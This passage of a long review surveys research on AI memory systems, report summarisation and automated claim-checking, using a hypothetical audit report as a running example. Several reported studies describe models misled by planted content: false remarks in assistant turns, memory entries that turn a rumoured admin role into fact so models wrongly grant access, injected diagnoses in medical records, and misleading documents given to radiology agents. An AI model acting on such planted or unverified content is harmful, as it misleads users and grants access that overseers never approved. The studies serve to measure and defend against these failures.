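| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
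| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

Most failures began at extraction. Apart from MemOS, every system that could be measured stored fewer than half of the facts it should have. Missed facts then led to missed updates. If a system never recorded that a user's health was good, it has no entry to change when the user's health gets worse. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less, but the systems made few updates of any kind.

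The conversations also contained false remarks, planted in the assistant's turns, that the user never confirmed. Memobase left out 81% of these, but it also stored very little else. MemOS, which stored the most, left out only 45%. The remaining remarks could become part of the user's record, where the assistant would later read its own mistakes as facts.

Longer conversations made the trade-off sharper. When Chen and colleagues padded each user's history to a million tokens with irrelevant dialogue, Mem0 extracted only 3.2% of the facts. MemOS extracted 81.9%, but the accuracy of its entries fell to 43.8%. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so the ranking would benefit from an independent test. The conversations were about personal lives, and the systems might perform differently on company accounts.

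A memory system can also answer wrongly because it failed to find a stored entry or because the entry had lost an important detail. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four systems (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) on tasks designed to tell these causes apart, and had GPT-5-mini classify each failure. A failure counted as *storage* if the fact was missing altogether, *summary* if the entry had lost a critical detail, and *retrieval* if the entry was sound but the system did not fetch it.

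To check the classifier, people labelled 364 cases by hand, and its output matched their labels in 358. They labelled 150 cases as correct, 106 as retrieval failures, 56 as storage failures and 52 as summary failures. The sample pools different tasks and systems, so these proportions are not failure rates for any one product.

The summary failures most resemble what happens in reports. One text stated that a character called Thorne starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher. The system stored that he builds them and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not" and added that he might tinker, although the right answer was a plain no. Another entry recorded a sea captain's habit of reciting a proverb but left out the condition that someone must first offer him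 black tea.

When the original text spread such a condition over several sentences, all four systems tended to lose it. Fetching more entries helped little, because the missing detail was no longer in any of them. Using a stronger model inside the memory system generally didn't help either. Garg and colleagues also tried storing every conversation word for word, which rules out storage and summary failures. This worked well for questions about conditions but poorly for questions that needed several scattered facts, because the search often missed some of them.

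### How storage removes doubt

A memory entry can keep every name, date and number from the original text and still mislead if it states a guess as fact. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an invented employee called Alice, who actually had permission only to view files on a computer system. A user remarked in passing that she had been promoted to administrator, and a model later had to decide whether to grant her requests.

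Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the remark into a firm statement in all five wordings. In mem0, "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" became "Alice's clearance is admin". A control system that stored each message word for word never did this. Kwon tried four different models to write mem0's notes, and each removed the doubt from at least four of the five wordings.

Kwon then bypassed storage and put differently worded entries directly into the prompts of five models. When the entry stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, each model wrongly granted 81% of requests, which were all the requests an administrator could have made. When the entry was "Alice is probably an admin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none, Llama 3.1 70B granted 24%, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B each granted 40%.

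Naming a source made much less difference than how confidently the claim was stated. Adding "a user states" to the flat claim lowered the rate substantially only for Haiku, to 47%. A false reference to a "system of record" changed nothing. In a second task, where a model approved spending against an inflated budget figure, the rate of wrong approvals was the same whether the figure came with no source, a named source or a forged one.

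Adding "reportedly" to a claim did little to make the models more cautious. Four of the five models granted as many requests when told "Alice is reportedly an admin" as when told the same thing without "reportedly", and Llama granted 68%. In a sample of 19 such decisions by each of three models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty in their explanations. Sonnet noted in 18 of its 19 that nobody had verified the claim, but still granted the request.

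The same errors can occur without anyone planting a false claim. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products corrected their entry and the model wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old entry stayed, with no sign of its age, and the model wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

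Labelling entries as unverified cut wrong grants from 72% to an average of about 37%. Telling the model not to trust the entry stopped wrong grants, but the model then referred every request to someone else, even when the entry was right. Telling the note-taking model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty worked better. Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the model still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently. Adding a second source worked best. With a reliable staff directory to consult, the three models tested made no wrong grants and still approved the legitimate requests.

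These scenarios show that the wording of a note can determine what a model does with it, and that note-taking software tends to change the wording in one direction. Kwon built them to isolate the effect, so they do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### The covenant email after three summaries

The same thing could happen to the email in the Harrow Mills file, which mentions that a bank covenant "might be breached" in the third quarter. Suppose the model summarises its material three times before it drafts the report:

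1. Notes on the batch: "Email reports possible covenant breach, Q3."
2. Summary of all the notes: "Covenant breach reported in Q3."
3. Summary for drafting: "Covenant breached in Q3."

The first version keeps the uncertainty of "might" by using "possible", but "reports" makes the email's speculation sound like an account of an event. The second version drops "possible" and leaves only "reported", the kind of word that most of the models in Kwon's test ignored. The third drops "reported", which was the last hint that the information came from somebody else. Although each version is a fair shortening of the one before it, the third misrepresents the email.

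The model uses the third summary to write sentence B, which states that the company breached its covenant in the third quarter. If the model then checks B against its notes, the two will agree. It may also write that the bank can now demand its money back, which would be a reasonable inference if the breach had happened. An editor who later deletes B might leave the sentence about the bank in place.

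Nothing else in the file would prompt a correction. If the file had contained a letter from the bank confirming that Harrow Mills had met the covenant, the model might have changed its notes, just as the two memory products changed Alice's entry when the conversation mentioned her new role. The only evidence against the third summary is the word "might" in an email that is no longer in the model's context. If the first note had cited the email and each summary had kept the citation, the model could at least have opened the email again.

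## Checking a report against its source record, claim by claim

Sentence B agrees with the model's notes, so only a comparison with the original email would reveal its error. Software that checks a report against its source record usually works in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim lost in the split, such as a name, a date or a condition.
3. Search the record for passages that bear on each claim.
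4. Judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, or into a list of doubtful claims for a person to review.

A mistake at one step can spoil the verdict even if every later step works.

### Splitting the report

A sentence can be partly right, as KPMG's description of UBS may have been, so each claim needs its own verdict. People also agree more often about single claims than about whole sentences. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, had three clinicians check each of 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patient's other notes. For AI-written summaries, agreement between the clinicians was 88.5% on single claims and 84.7% on whole sentences.

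Splitting a summary into claims can also change its meaning. One summary in that study listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and gave their results as no heart or lung disease and no infection around the eyes. The splitting model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, but a heart ultrasound doesn't examine the eyes.

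Conditions are easily lost when a sentence is split into claims. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool splits this into three claims, the first of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million, with no date or exclusion. Another tool keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year would make the entire claim false even if the figure were right. Their method attaches the date and the exclusion to the main claim as separate parts, and the judge marks which part is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its accuracy scores differed from human scores by about eight percentage points on average, compared with roughly nine for the other two tools. The gain is small, though biographies may contain fewer conditions than a loan agreement.

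Errors in splitting text into claims seem fairly common but mostly harmless. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, five of them slight changes of meaning. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes 50 sets of claims that a model extracted from biomedical answers. The model split one fact into several claims in 12 sets, left several facts together in eight, and added a claim that the answer never made in 6%. Added claims are the worst of these faults because the checker may then report an error the writer did not make.

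Sentences A, B and D in the Harrow Mills draft are short enough to count as one claim each, but they need context. A becomes "Harrow Mills's revenue fell 6.3% from 2024 to 2025", and in B "the company" becomes "Harrow Mills". A model might also write "the third quarter of 2025" in B, which would add an unsupported claim, because neither the draft nor the email gives a year for that quarter. D does not say which accounts the auditor qualified. The 2024 accounts are a reasonable guess, because only the 2024 revenue figure is audited, but the checker should record this as a guess.

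### Finding the right passages

A checker can read all four entries in the Harrow Mills file for every claim, but it has to search a 20,000-page audit file. Search software can match words or numerical representations of meaning. Many systems do both, then use another model to reorder the results. The search can still miss relevant evidence, such as a bank's letter that agrees to overlook a breach but might never use the word "covenant".

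Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tried to separate failures of search from failures of judgement. They ran 293 claims through an open model with nine billion parameters, first with small collections that contained little except the relevant evidence. A single search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and for 33 of those the model had been given the complete evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of these 33. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch poorly supported verdicts overturned it.

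One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage backed it.

The researchers then replaced the small collections with the full ones, which included about 20 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the system search repeatedly did not recover the loss. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a similar gap on 63 real-world claims. Accuracy was 38.1% with one search, 47.6% when the model could ask for a second, and 87.3% when the researchers supplied the right evidence. On 55 claims about climate, the second search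 slightly lowered accuracy.

Checking therefore gains most from a better judge when the record is small and from a better search when it is very large, with an audit file somewhere between. Citations in the draft would narrow the search, but the checker would still need to look beyond the cited page when that page is irrelevant, as it was for KPMG's footnote about UBS.

### Judging claims A, B and D

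The 6.3% in claim A does not appear in the file, so to check it a judge has to find two revenue figures, subtract one from the other and divide by the right one. A language model may do this correctly, but ordinary software is more reliable. *DOSSIER* describes a system for medical records in which a model translates a claim into a database query. The database runs the query on the patient's data, and a doctor can scan the rows that come back. This method works better for figures and dates in tables than for emails.

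The 6.3% is arithmetically correct, but A omits the word "unaudited". A strict judge would therefore mark A as only partly supported, while a lenient one would pass it.

Claim B shares nearly all its important words with the email, so a judge that relied on similarity would pass it too. The judge has to treat the degree of certainty as part of the claim. The email neither confirms nor contradicts B, so the best of the three labels listed above is "not addressed". VeriFact would label it "Not Supported", which covers partial support as well as contradiction, according to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). Under either scheme, a person would see the claim.

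For D, the search finds nothing about the auditor's opinion, so the verdict is again "not addressed". It is not "false", because the audit report may exist but be missing from the file, or the search may have failed to find it. The opposite claim, that the auditor did not qualify the accounts, is just as unsupported. *VERGE* (2026), on software that extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes, describes a safeguard against treating a lack of evidence as proof. If the software records that a patient does not have a symptom, a checker searches the whole note for text stating that the patient does.

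Claims are harder to check when the record changes over time, because the judge has to take dates into account. If the file held a bank's letter from October confirming that Harrow Mills had met its covenant, the judge would need to give it more weight than the earlier email. Chung and colleagues presented the evidence to their judge in order of date and of relevance, and the order made little difference to accuracy. They suspect that the model made little use of the dates.

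The last step is to combine the verdicts into a score. These claims score one out of three if A passes and zero if it fails. A lender could not tell from either score that B is the claim most likely to lose the company its loan. Scores also depend on how finely the software splits the text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that some models extract up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. A list of doubtful claims, each with the relevant passages, is more useful to an editor than a percentage.

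### VeriFact, a checker for hospital records

VeriFact follows the five steps closely. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts. For each claim, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 of those facts, and the same model labels the claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed and writes an explanation.

In one published example, VeriFact checked 30 claims about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and labelled 27 as Supported, two as Not Supported and one as Not Addressed. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors intubated him, but according to his notes, they intubated him for a procedure. He did have septic shock and was intubated, but the causal link between the two was fabricated.

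Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact against the majority verdict of the three clinicians on each statement, with other doctors settling the cases where all three disagreed. At best, VeriFact matched this verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims in AI-written summaries. Results kept improving as the software retrieved more facts, up to 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who had information missing from the notes. It often confused the two negative labels, and even with those merged, it matched the clinicians on only about 79% of statements.

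The researchers compared clinicians with one another but compared VeriFact with a majority verdict, which is steadier than any one person's. This favours the software and weakens their suggestion that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. High agreement is also easy to reach when most statements are correct. If 90% are supported, two checkers who each said "supported" at random nine times out of ten would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In the version that the researchers examined most closely, VeriFact never labelled a sentence in an AI-written summary Not Addressed, so it might have flagged sentence D, but under the wrong label.

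The clinicians' own verdicts were less reliable than the 88.5% figure suggests. When at least one of the three labelled a claim in an AI-written summary Not Supported, agreement was 34.0%. If one clinician rejects a claim and the other two accept it, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, an agreement rate of 33.3%. So the typical objection probably came from one clinician outvoted by the other two. That clinician may have been wrong, or may have been the only one to find the relevant note.

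### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

Three numbers describe how well a checker finds errors. *Recall* is the share of false claims that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false. Unlike the other two, precision also depends on the share of all claims that are false.

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, of which 8 are false, and the checker has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. On average it will flag 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 false claims and 0.05 × 192 = 9.6 correct ones. That makes 16 flags, of which 40% are right, and it leaves 1.6 errors in the report. In general, if π is the share of claims that are false, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate,

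precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same checker gives very different results if the share of false claims changes:

| False claims among 200 | Errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2%) | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% | 0.8 |
| 8 (4%) | 6.4 | 9.6 | 40% | 1.6 |
| 100 (50%) | 80 | 5 | 94% | 20 |

Researchers often test checkers on collections in which about half the examples contain an error, as in the bottom row. Errors are usually rarer in real documents, as in the top two rows. According to *PremiseCheck* (2026), 308 of 6,466 comments in a set of peer reviews contained a factual error, or 4.8%. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, found hallucinations in 87 of 4,418 replies from mental health chatbots, or 1.97%. Errors were so rare that some of the people recruited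 to look for them never saw one.

A precision of 40% can still save a lot of work. The clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours labeling claims, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, reviewing 16 flags takes about 40 minutes, while checking all 200 claims takes eight hours. But an editor who finds that most flags are mistaken may start to dismiss them all.

Running a second check on the flagged claims would remove many false alarms. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 5.1 correct flags and 0.5 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 91%. But it would also remove the flags from some real errors, raising the number left in the report from 1.6 to 2.9. Two runs of the same model would probably repeat many of each other's mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

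### Small models, large models and experts

The judging step tests whether the record *entails* the report's claim, meaning that if the record is true, the claim must be true too. "Harrow Mills settled the claim on 12 March" entails that it settled the claim in March, but "might be breached" does not entail "breached". Some judges are small models trained only for this test. They are inexpensive, and an organisation can run them on its own computers, which matters when the record is confidential.

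*FISCAL* (2025) adapts one of these, a seven-billion-parameter model called MiniCheck, to finance by training it on synthetic pairs of claims and documents. On one test of financial claims, 89% of the adapted model's positive verdicts were correct, but it gave a positive verdict in only 58% of the cases that warranted one. On a second test the figures were 87% and 47%, compared with 85% and 39% for the original MiniCheck. The adapted model also outperformed a general model with ten times as many parameters. The financial training helped, but the model still missed around half of the positive cases, so a person still needs to check its results.

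MiniCheck did badly on peer reviews. *PremiseCheck* breaks each reviewer's comment into the factual assumptions it rests on and checks them against the paper under review. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong comment is rated more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The system scored 63.0% with its usual judge but 54.0% with MiniCheck. MiniCheck scored 59.5% when it compared whole comments with the paper, so splitting them apparently made errors harder for it to detect. Even 63.0% is weak, perhaps because reviewers mix facts with opinions.

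Small models can also learn the style of their training examples too well. Nirujan and colleagues planted errors in summaries of software bug reports and trained small models to find them. The best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89 out of 1, averaged over summaries with and without errors. Its training and test errors were both planted, so it might do worse on errors that models make naturally.

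Large general models need only a prompt. They can follow instructions about certainty and explain their verdicts, but they cost more to run. They are still much faster than experts. *Artificial Authority* describes a test by Croxford and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini rated the quality of clinical summaries in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. Agreement between the model and the physicians was about 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But those ratings covered whole summaries, and a summary can be well organised and complete but have one wrong dose.

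Both models and people do much worse without a record to check against. Hussain and colleagues studied chatbot replies that had no source documents, so judges had to rely on general knowledge and a sense of what good counselling looks like. Leading models were right only 52% of the time. The human checkers averaged an F1 of 0.54, even after the researchers dropped everyone who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental health professionals scored 0.43, below the general public's 0.67, but the group included only nine professionals, so their low score may be partly chance.

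### Planted errors in text and in agents' work

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of large models as judges. The team built about 42,000 pairs in English and Chinese, each with a correct item and a version with an error added, and tested 14 models on a sample. Models could answer that an item contained a hallucination, that it did not, or that they were uncertain. An uncertain answer earned half a point.

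The first part consisted of passages from Wikipedia and answers to factual questions. The researchers had moved facts to the wrong person or place, altered numbers or invented details. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 85% of the time in English, while most other models scored between 50% and 72%. Finding the exact words that were wrong was harder, and Gemini scored 73% on that. Letting models reason at length helped somewhat, and giving them web search results generally helped more. The models had no source document for this part, so it mainly tests what they know.

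The researchers also wrote encyclopedia-style descriptions of nonexistent people and things. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of the English ones and, judging by its score, rejected the rest. A checker this cautious would send a lot to human reviewers, but it would have approved none of these descriptions.

The part on agents is closer to checking a report against a file, because everything needed to judge an item is in the text. Each item is a log of an AI agent's work, containing the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its calls to software tools and the results. The planted errors were plans built on an invented premise, calls to the wrong tool or with the wrong inputs, and misreadings of what a tool had returned. GPT-5.4 did best in English, with 72.4%. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and the other 13 models all scored between 45% and 55%, about what random guessing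 would achieve.

These results are a reason not to give a model a long log and ask whether anything in it is wrong. They are weaker evidence about checking one short claim against a few passages, which is an easier task. Qiu and colleagues also trained two small models on 5,000 of their pairs. Both improved on the researchers' own test but got worse on outside tests of English text and of agents, which is consistent with the models having learned to recognise planted errors.

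### Looking for what the report leaves out

Claim-checking misses omissions because it starts from the report's own sentences. A report that said only "Harrow Mills had audited revenue of £41.2m in 2024" would get a perfect score. To find omissions, the checker has to work from the record to the report.

This takes four checks for the Harrow Mills file. The draft gives the 2024 revenue only indirectly, through the percentage in A. It gives the 2025 revenue the same way but omits the word "unaudited". This check catches that omission, which a lenient judge of A would miss. The draft also presents the possible covenant breach as an actual one and leaves out the settlement with the supplier.

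An audit file of 8 million words contains too many facts to check whether the report includes each one, and a good report leaves out nearly all of them, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. In Grolleau and colleagues' method for hospital discharge summaries, senior physicians choose three key facts for each patient, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Ten language models then vote on whether the AI-written summary includes each fact, and vote separately on whether it contradicts any of them.

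The researchers tested this on 30 patients, with seven physicians judging the same summaries. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from guessing. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the ten models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.81 with the physicians' majority. A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. This comparison is fairer than the VeriFact study's because it measures both the physicians and the models against a majority. With only 90 key facts, the difference could be due to chance, but the test indicates that the models were about as reliable as one physician.

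The summaries omitted many key facts. When GPT-4o wrote them in a single step, they included only 48% of the key facts. Going through the notes one at a time and adding to the draft raised this to 65%. The models judged by vote that the summaries contradicted 10% to 25% of the key facts, depending on the system, and every system omitted more facts than it contradicted. One summary said a patient had started a blood thinner, when the patient had switched to it from another one.

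The physicians chose the key facts from the doctor's original discharge summary, so anything that doctor forgot was unlikely to become a key fact. For an audit, it would be safer to list the required topics, such as the auditor's opinion, loan covenants and legal disputes, before anyone drafts the report. Checking the Harrow Mills file against such a list would have shown that it has no information about the auditor's opinion, a gap that a model might fill with an invented one.

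Omissions also seem harder for software to detect. Hussain and colleagues trained classifiers on features that a language model extracted from chatbot replies. On two datasets, the best F1 scores were 0.72 and 0.85 for hallucinations, but 0.64 and 0.59 for omissions.

### When the record itself is wrong

VeriFact treats everything in a patient's notes as true. Chung and colleagues point out that medical records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied from earlier notes. A doctor may write a new note correcting a mistake, but the old note stays in the file, where the search can still retrieve it as support for a false claim.

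The record may also contain text written by AI. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took the records of 300 hospital patients and had a model add a possible diagnosis to one note in each record, where the diagnosis appeared nowhere else. Other models then summarised the records. The main one, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model nearly always kept the wording tentative. Standard measures of summary quality did not register the change.

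A claim-checker would have passed these summaries, since the altered record supported them. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases considered only 14 of the added diagnoses unjustified. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

Checks can reduce the harm a misleading document does, but they don't eliminate it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested six AI agents on radiology tasks, some of which included a misleading document. When the only safeguard was a limit on what the agents could access, they made a serious error, such as naming the wrong side of the body, in 14.9% of ordinary tasks and 25.0% of those with a misleading document. Adding fixed rules and a language model as a checker cut these rates to 8.3% and 17.4%. Both rates fell by about seven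 percentage points, but serious errors were still about twice as likely in tasks with a misleading document.

When two documents disagree about a claim, neither "supported" nor "contradicted" describes it adequately. Some sets of test claims therefore have a fourth label for conflicting evidence, but software has used it poorly. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a recent fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

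Rules can settle some conflicts in advance. If Harrow Mills's internal accounts gave 2024 revenue as £41.9m, a checker following a rule that audited figures take precedence would use the audited £41.2m. No such rule would help with two emails from the finance department if one sender expected a covenant breach and the other ruled it out. The checker should show the editor both emails, with their dates and senders, and leave the claim unresolved until someone asks the bank.

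## Redundant statements: how they arise and how they are found

To find repetition, a checker has to compare a report's statements with one another. Checking each claim against the record does not reveal it. If a report correctly gives Harrow Mills's 2024 revenue five times, all five statements pass.

### Why long runs repeat themselves

Batches of documents often overlap. An audit file may hold the same loan agreement as a draft, a signed copy and an email attachment. If a model reads these in different batches, it may take notes on each, and the later notes then repeat the earlier ones. If several models draft sections separately, the one writing about risk may describe a loan covenant that the debt section already describes.

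*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) observes that "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports, often rely on a few sources and reuse the same material in several sections with slightly different wording. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) classifies the failures in about 1,000 such reports. Redundant content made up 2.51% of failures, compared with 18.95% for fabricated content. Redundancy tended to occur alongside poor integration of sources and a disorganised structure.

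Models also repeat themselves because they favour the most probable response. In *Nomad*, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) found that agents exploring a set of documents kept making the same observations, even over several hundred attempts. The paper lists the titles of six reports that OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote about one collection of UN and WHO documents, and all six titles mention "crises" or a "polycrisis".

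### Scoring pairs of paragraphs

Fan and colleagues say that a model often misses subtle repetition when it reads a whole report, so their method gives GPT-4o two paragraphs at a time. GPT-4o scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the paragraphs share no viewpoints, examples or expressions. The report's score is the average of these scores. The researchers left out the first and last paragraphs, where some repetition is acceptable, and used at most 30 pairs per report.

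They scored 100 reports from each of four commercial systems:

| System | Average length in tokens | Redundancy score (4 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The shortest reports repeated themselves least and the longest repeated themselves most, so the scores may partly reflect length.

To validate the method, three experts scored 120 reports from Qwen's system. The researchers then adjusted GPT-4o's instructions until its scores came close to the experts' average. The remaining difference in redundancy scores averaged 0.31 points. This probably understates the difference on other reports, because the researchers measured it on the same reports they used for the adjustments.

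In a second test, experts ranked three reports on each of 120 topics, and GPT-4o's scores for quality and redundancy matched 61.11% of their rankings. The researchers may have counted each report's place separately, because 61.11% is 220 out of 360 but isn't a whole number out of 120. In that case, random guessing would match 33%. The test doesn't show how well the redundancy score would match the experts' rankings on its own.

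An average score can hide serious repetition. Suppose a report has 20 paragraphs between its introduction and conclusion, and two of them are identical. Those two are one of 190 possible pairs. If that pair scores 0 and all the others score 4, the report averages 3.98. If the software picks 30 pairs at random, it has only a 16% chance of including the identical one.

### Entailment and similarity

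A more exact definition uses entailment. A new claim is redundant if the existing text entails it, and two claims are equivalent if each entails the other. If *T* is the existing text, *a* and *b* are claims, and ⊨ means "entails", then

*a* is redundant if *T* ⊨ *a*

*a* and *b* are equivalent if *a* ⊨ *b* and *b* ⊨ *a*

Similarity is cheaper to compute, and there are two common ways to do it. One is to divide the number of words that two statements share by the number of different words in both. The other compares their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Neither is a test of entailment, as these pairs illustrate:

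| First statement | Second statement | Words shared | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaudited revenue for 2025 was £38.6m | Unaudited revenue for 2025 was £36.8m | 5 of 7 | Neither way |
| Twelve employees resigned | A dozen staff quit | 0 of 7 | Both ways |
| Revenue fell 6.3% in 2025 (A) | Sales declined by roughly 6% (C) | 0 of 10 | A entails C |

The two revenue statements contradict each other, but their word overlap is 0.71. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes software that removes duplicate claims at a threshold of 0.7. A filter that applied this threshold to single words would delete one of the statements, and with it the evidence that one of them is wrong.

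The same test would miss the resignations completely. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found the same problem with news articles in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. Their software, which compared sequences of words, matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten.

Embeddings handle paraphrase better but often miss a detail that changes the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two nearly identical sentences about research grants whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

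Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two possible answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because the models respond to how a number looks. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), similarity followed the spelling of numbers more closely than their size in 19 of 24 models.

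An entailment test can correct many of these mistakes. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that groups claims from several news articles by their embeddings. Because "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings, the system merges two claims only if each entails the other. Without that test, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90% to 71%.

For Harrow Mills, A entails C if "sales" means revenue and both claims cover the same year. C does not entail A, because "roughly 6%" could also describe a fall of 5.8%. C is therefore redundant, and the editor can delete it. If C had come first, A would still have added the exact figure, so software should delete the less specific claim, not simply the later one. A word-overlap check would keep both claims. Embeddings would probably place A and C close together, but similarity is the same in both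 directions, so it could not show which claim to delete.

Applied strictly, the entailment definition counts some useful statements as redundant. A report that lists revenue of £41.2m and then £38.6m already entails a fall of 6.3%, but readers still benefit from having the percentage worked out. A practical rule can be narrower. Under the instructions in *DailyReport* (2026), a model should treat a claim as a duplicate if another claim completely covers its core fact, but keep both if they contain different specific data.

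### The cost of comparing everything

Comparing every statement with every other one takes

n(n − 1)/2

comparisons for *n* statements. That makes 19,900 pairs for 200 statements, and 39,800 entailment tests if the software checks both directions. With 400 statements, the number of pairs rises to 79,800.

The statements in most of these pairs are unrelated, so software can first search for likely matches. *RARE* (2026) uses embeddings to find similar statements, then has a language model decide whether they express the same fact. If the search returned the five closest matches for each of 200 statements, the model would judge at most 1,000 pairs, about 5% of all possible pairs.

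This is a better use of embeddings because the second step can reject "30 killed" as a match for "47 killed". The second step cannot recover a pair that the search missed, so the search should err toward returning too many candidates. Comparing pairs also misses claims that follow only from several statements together, as A follows from the two revenue figures.

### When repetition looks like evidence

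Redundancy wastes a reader's time and can make a hallucination more convincing. Suppose three notes say that Harrow Mills breached its covenant, but all three are based on the email saying that it "might". A model drafting the report may treat them as three independent sources.

Counting copies of one report as independent reports could make a breach seem much more likely than the evidence supports. Suppose the chance of a breach is 20% before anyone reads the file, and a source is four times as likely to report a breach if one happened as if none did. One such report raises the chance to 50%. Three independent reports raise it to 94%, but three copies of one report leave it at 50%.

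Metales and colleagues tested whether repeating a false claim makes models more likely to accept it. They invented people, wrote 80 false claims about them and asked four models whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the false claims after seeing one news report of each, and 71% after seeing three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Acceptance of true claims about invented people rose similarly, so the copies did not help the models tell true from false. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, which left little room for an increase. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, could have been due to chance.

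The researchers then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. The note made no significant difference to the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones. It had accepted most claims when given only one report, so it was not simply counting the three reprints as one source.

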